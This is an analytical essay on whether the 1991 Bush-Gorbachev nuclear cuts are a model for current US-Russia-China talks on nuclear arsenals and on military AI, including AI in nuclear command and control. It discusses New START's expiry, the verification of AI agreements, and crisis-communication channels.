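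Fear that the Kremlin might lose control of its arsenal best explains the timing of Bush's speech. The Arms Control Association's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (PNIs) on Tactical Nuclear Weapons at a Glance* cites this concern along with the break-up of the Eastern bloc. The Bulletin's directors counted the failed coup as good news because it removed opponents of arms control, but Bush evidently also took it as a warning. The September cuts, which people now cite as a sign of falling risk, were partly a response to a recent increase in risk.

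Jack Mendelsohn of the Arms Control Association explained the logic at the time in the Los Angeles Times article *Global Nuclear Threat Eased, Hardly Ended*. He said that if the United States took tactical weapons off its ships, that might help the Soviets do "what they think themselves they ought to do", which was to withdraw and destroy theirs.

The cuts were also easier because Bush was giving up weapons he could spare. Germany had reunified and the Warsaw Pact was gone, so short-range weapons in West Germany no longer had any sensible targets. He kept the B-2 bomber and the missile defence programme, which critics of his speech had wanted him to drop.

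The case that public protest led to arms cuts is strongest for the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range weapons. According to the Bulletin's timeline, Western European opposition to American missiles "inspired" that treaty. Even there the link is indirect, because NATO deployed the missiles in 1983 despite enormous demonstrations, and the ban came only after Gorbachev took power. The mass marches were long over by September 1991. Protest may have helped make disarmament respectable among politicians, but it is hard to credit protest with the sudden cuts made that month.

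Leaders today could repeat some of what produced the cuts. They could start negotiating before they expect to succeed, keep exchanging data when relations are bad, and give up weapons they no longer need while inviting a rival to do the same. They could also accept an offer like Gorbachev's on tactical weapons. Russia still has nearly 1,800 of these, and no treaty has ever limited them. But no American president can arrange for a rival to run out of money, lose its alliance and gain a leader who wants to disarm, all within a few years. These conditions probably determined whether deep cuts were possible, with leaders' choices determining how much they achieved.

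### What lasted and what lapsed

The physical changes have lasted best. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine have no nuclear arsenals of their own, and most of the tactical weapons withdrawn in 1991 no longer exist. The United States keeps only about 100 nuclear bombs in Europe, and Russia says all its tactical warheads are in central storage.

The agreements have fared worse. START expired in December 2009. Its intended successor, START II, never entered into force, and talks on a START III ended without agreement. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, but in 2023 the two governments stopped exchanging the data it required. It expired on 5 February 2026.

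Just before that, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Science and Security Board, asked both countries to keep to the central limits anyway. Russia had offered to do so. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian daily Kommersant. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all.

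In late September, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In mid-November, the American ambassador to NATO said a new treaty covering all the nuclear powers was possible, according to RIA Novosti's *В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений* (2026).

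There is no sign yet of a rush to load more warheads onto missiles. Kristensen and colleagues count 1,796 deployed strategic warheads in Russia and 1,670 in the United States. Both numbers exceed the old New START limit mainly because they include weapons stored at bomber bases, which the treaty counted differently. World stocks are still falling, but only because the two countries are dismantling retired warheads. The number of warheads available for military use is rising, and China's arsenal of about 620 warheads is growing fast.

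On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Reagan and Gorbachev had made the same vow 41 years earlier. Bush and Gorbachev's 1991 announcements weren't legally binding either, but they named the weapons that would be removed. The Shenzhen declaration doesn't commit anyone to removing any warheads, and Putin acknowledged afterwards that its goals were not ambitious.

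## How the Bulletin argues from 1991 to talks on nuclear weapons and AI

The Bulletin had been calling for talks among the United States, China and Russia for almost two years when Trump, Xi and Putin promised their dialogue in Shenzhen. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Closer than ever* (2025), which accompanied the 89-second setting, the Science and Security Board wrote that the three countries together had the power to destroy civilisation. It thought their leaders could pull the world back if they would "seriously commence good-faith discussions about the global threats outlined here". Those threats included climate change, disease and AI as well as nuclear weapons.

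The board's requests in January 2026 were narrower. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists statement, it wrote that the United States and Russia can "resume dialogue about limiting their nuclear arsenals". It left China out of that item but included it in the one on AI, writing that all three countries can discuss "meaningful guidelines" for using AI in their militaries, particularly in nuclear command and control. In a longer section on nuclear risk, the board asked all nuclear adversaries to explain their doctrines and plans to each other and to set up channels for managing a crisis.

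The board made a modest request for guidelines and did not propose a treaty on AI or limits on the models that companies train. The press release, *Failure of Leadership* (Starkey, 2026), shortens the request to "international guidelines on the use of AI", which sounds much broader.

### Who brings up 1991

Both statements mention 1991 only in the timeline at the end, which lists every setting. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists statement, the timeline also includes a more general appeal from 2019, when the board wrote that the Clock had moved away from catastrophe before "because wise leaders acted" under pressure from citizens. The Bulletin's *2020 Doomsday Clock statement* (2020) similarly says of turning back the hands, "We have done it before".

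The clearest appeal to 1991 comes from John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor in chief, who also edited both statements. In a June 2026 Salon interview, *Risk of nuclear catastrophe is worse than ever. We can change that*, he argued that the danger is "fixable". He said that in 1991 and 1992 the Russian and American leaders "just talked" and disposed of thousands of nuclear weapons by agreement, without long treaty negotiations.

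Mecklin cited the cuts rather than the Clock setting, and the cuts are better evidence. But he left out the nine years of START negotiations that came before them and the failed coup that made Bush hurry. He also doesn't think the present leaders could repeat the achievement, and told Salon that they are "clearly not up to the task, so we need new ones."

In the same interview, Mecklin called the AI arms race between the United States and China stupid and said smart leaders would negotiate a way out of it. He did not connect this to 1991.

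Alexandra Bell, the Bulletin's president, has spoken only in general terms. *Doomsday Clock moves to 85 seconds to midnight* (Levy, 2026) quotes her at the 2026 announcement: "The clock has turned back before. And it can again." She told CBS News that every move away from midnight had happened because experts were working on solutions and the public "was demanding action". "Every" is too strong, because protest probably had little to do with the sudden cuts of 1991.

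Levy and CBS News also mention the 17-minute setting, but as background in the reporters' own words. A reader could easily but wrongly think that Bell had cited it.

Jon Wolfsthal, a member of the Science and Security Board, appealed to "the lessons of the Cold War" in the press release. One of these, he told Starkey, is that "the only way to reduce nuclear dangers is through binding agreement". Mecklin draws nearly the opposite lesson, because he was impressed that the two governments acted without a treaty in 1991. The record suggests that governments can act faster without a treaty, but that the results last longer with one.

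### The argument in steps

Nobody at the Bulletin seems to have set out the whole argument from 1991 to talks on AI. Pieced together from these remarks and the two statements, it would go roughly like this:

1. The United States and the Soviet Union were hostile, and the risk of nuclear war was high.
2. Their leaders talked, and then cut their arsenals and took weapons off alert.
3. The risk fell as a result.
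4. The United States, Russia and China are now rivals in a similar position.
5. Their leaders can therefore lower the risk by talking, and the talks can cover AI too.

The Bulletin's claims about the past are reasonably sound if "as a result" allows that the Soviet Union's troubles also contributed. Most of the difficulty is in drawing conclusions about the present from them.

A single success is enough to refute the claim that nuclear rivals can never disarm, but it is weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed. The Bulletin may not need stronger evidence, because the drawbacks of talks are very small compared with the harm of a nuclear war, so even a small chance of success would justify holding them. Still, a government can use talks to stall while it builds, and a vague declaration can make the public think that someone has dealt with the problem.

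### Three powers instead of two

In 1991 two governments had nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, and their arsenals were close enough in size for equal limits to make sense. Today the United States and Russia each have at least six times as many warheads in their stockpiles as China. China has refused to join arms reduction talks, saying the other two should cut much further first. An equal limit would either require enormous cuts from the United States and Russia or encourage China to build thousands of weapons.

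There is also a difficulty with parity, which can satisfy two nuclear powers but may not satisfy three. Suppose the United States wanted as many warheads as Russia and China combined, because it might have to fight both, and Russia wanted as many as the United States and China combined. If *u*, *r* and *c* are the sizes of the three arsenals, the demands are *u* ≥ *r* + *c* and *r* ≥ *u* + *c*. Adding them gives 0 ≥ 2*c*, so both can be met only if China has no warheads.

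This objection is much weaker against the request about AI. A rule that a human must decide on nuclear use means the same thing for a country with 620 warheads as for one with 4,400, so no one has to agree on a ratio. This may be why the board asked for three-way talks on AI but only two-way talks on arsenals, although it didn't explain the choice.

### Companies

Bush could order bombers off alert because the government owned them, but private companies build the most advanced AI systems. An essay on AI risk in the December 2025 issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists describes AI development as driven by "some of the most powerful companies on Earth". A president who promised a rival that American AI would not exceed a certain level of ability would need laws or contracts to make the companies comply, and the companies would fight hard over the terms.

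Nuclear command and control is different because the armed forces decide whether to install the software, even though companies may write it. The armed forces follow the president's orders, so a president today has about as much power to act here as Bush had. The objection is much more serious if 1991 is used as a model for slowing down AI in general, which is closer to what Mecklin meant when he talked about the race with China.

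### Counting software

START worked because missiles are large and stay in one place. Inspectors could visit a silo, and satellite images could show that a bomber's wings had been removed. Software has no comparable physical form to inspect. An engineer can copy it in seconds, change it overnight and restore the old version after inspectors leave.

Researchers have made some progress on ways to check compliance with agreements about large-scale AI, mostly by monitoring the hardware. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which fill large buildings and use a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways for governments to check what such chips are doing. Some rely on security features inside the chips or monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people,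 for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and his colleagues caution that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies.

Even if all six methods worked, they would be of little use for the guidelines the Bulletin wants. A program that sorts radar warnings for a general doesn't need thousands of chips. To check it, foreign inspectors would have to examine the warning and command systems that a country's deterrent depends on, and no nuclear power will let them.

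The 1991 precedent is of some help in talks on nuclear weapons and AI. Bush and Gorbachev withdrew their tactical nuclear weapons without inspections. Each did so partly because he wanted to be rid of them anyway. An agreement to keep humans in charge of nuclear use could work the same way. No leader wants a machine to start a war without approval, whatever the other side does, so cheating on a plain ban on this would bring little benefit.

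Faster decisions are more tempting, because a government that believes its rival's software can assess an attack in ten seconds may not want its own officers to take five minutes. It can't inspect that software to check, so an unverified promise is least reliable in a case like this.

The 1972 SALT agreement limited missile launchers, which were easy to count. By 1974, according to the Clock timeline in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists statement, both sides had technology that let them put more warheads on each missile, and the earlier gains seemed "like a mirage". An AI agreement that limited only chips could lose its effect in the same way if developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

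### No collapse this time

The conditions that made deep cuts possible in 1991 are mostly missing today. Neither Russia nor China has a leader who wants to disarm, and neither is about to collapse. The weapons Bush gave up had also lost most of their purpose, whereas the American, Russian and Chinese militaries are adopting AI because they expect it to be useful. Steve Fetter, another member of the Science and Security Board, told Starkey that the emphasis on technological competition was making it harder to build the cooperation needed to deal with the risks.

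Some people draw a darker lesson from the end of the Cold War. Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia later invaded it. When Salon's interviewer raised this with Mecklin, he called it a false example because the weapons were Soviet, "the keys were in Moscow", and trying to build an arsenal would only have brought the invasion forward. He is right that Ukraine could not have used the weapons when it gave them up. But Russia also broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders, and governments deciding whether to disarm will notice that regardless of who controlled the weapons.

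### What rivals managed before 1991

A defender of the Bulletin can drop the comparison with 1991 and still have a decent argument. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the hand has moved 27 times, and the timeline shows eight moves away from midnight. Five of the eight came between 1960 and 1988, when hardly anyone expected the Soviet Union to disappear. The reasons for those five moves included the test ban of 1963 and the arms treaties of 1972 and 1987.

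When she ran the Bulletin, Rachel Bronson cited one of these cases in The Brussels Times' *Real and palpable fear*, noting that the Clock moved from 7 minutes to 12 in the year after the Cuban missile crisis. A speaker in *Looming Threat of Nuclear Weapons, AI and Climate Crisis Move Doomsday Clock* said more broadly that Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their arsenals even while they "fought proxy wars". The speaker lists Yuri Andropov among the leaders who did so, but he signed no arms agreement with Reagan. Rivals don't always reach agreement, and the talks between these two broke down in 1983.

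The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers illustrate what a limited channel can do. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1985 to have experts study the idea, which US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had promoted. Their foreign ministers signed the agreement in September 1987, and the centres opened in Washington and Moscow the next year. Staff at the two centres exchange written notices over a dedicated link.

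Under a 1988 agreement, for example, each side gives the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, including the planned date, launch area and expected impact area. An officer who sees a missile on radar can then check it against the notice, and if they match, nobody has to alert the president. The centres later also carried the data the two sides had to exchange under their arms treaties.

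None of this required trust or much goodwill. Both governments test missiles, and neither wants the other to mistake a test for an attack. A false notice would also be risky, because the other side's radar would soon show that the missile was going somewhere else.

The channel has kept working through years of very bad relations between Russia and the United States. Russia stopped sending the notices required by New START in 2023 but said it would go on announcing its missile launches. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and warned Washington through the centres about half an hour beforehand. The warning reduced the risk of a mistaken American reaction, though that risk was probably already low.

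The centres have serious limits. They don't remove any weapons, and they handle routine notices, while leaders in a crisis use a separate hotline that dates from 1963. Notices can also fail to reach the right people. Norway told Russia in advance about the scientific rocket that caused the scare of January 1995, but the message never got to the radar crews. The agreement to create the centres also came in 1987, when the Cold War was already easing and Reagan and Gorbachev signed their missile treaty, so the centres are better evidence that an existing channel can survive hostility than that hostile governments will create one.

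China has no equivalent arrangement with the United States, though it has shown some interest in the practice. It gave Washington some notice before it tested a long-range missile over the Pacific in September 2024, its first such test since 1980 according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

A similar link for AI seems feasible. Governments could use it to report that an autonomous drone had strayed across a border by mistake, or to say which steps in a nuclear decision they keep for people. The first message would be more useful because the other side could compare it with what the drone did next, whereas it would have to trust the second without checking. Mecklin suggested steps on this scale to Salon, saying that governments don't necessarily need new treaties and could start with agreements on notifications and a promise to respect the old limits.

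### Where the talks stand

The best-known commitment on AI and nuclear weapons came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made much the same commitment in 2022. Neither commitment is legally binding or includes a means of verification, and Russia did not take part in either. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Russia has said publicly that it plans to bring AI into its nuclear command and control.

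The Lima commitment also doesn't cover the use of AI that is most likely to come first. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists statement, the board cites the head of US Strategic Command, who said that a human will always make the final decision but that AI could become part of the systems that support it. Suppose a president has six minutes to respond to a warning from such a system that an attack is almost certainly under way. The president would still be in control in the sense that Biden and Xi meant, but would have little basis for rejecting the warning. The board warned of "a too-heavy dependence on black-box systems" for this reason. Useful guidelines would have to cover the advice as well as the decision, for instance by requiring separate confirmation from sensors that don't use the same software.

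Russia and the United States have not agreed on what should follow New START. China has proposed that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise never to use nuclear weapons first against one another. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, China raised this twice in 2024 and the other four did not respond. Russia has long argued that any wider agreement should also count British and French weapons.

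The dialogue on nuclear risks that the three leaders promised in Shenzhen could cover AI in command and control without settling any of this. Their officials also have a forum, the P5 Process, in which the same five nuclear-weapon states have met on and off since 2009. It has produced a shared glossary of nuclear terms and some joint statements, but no cuts in weapons. Bell, who worked on arms control at the State Department before she joined the Bulletin, told Miller of The New York Times in early 2025 that there are "no quick fixes."
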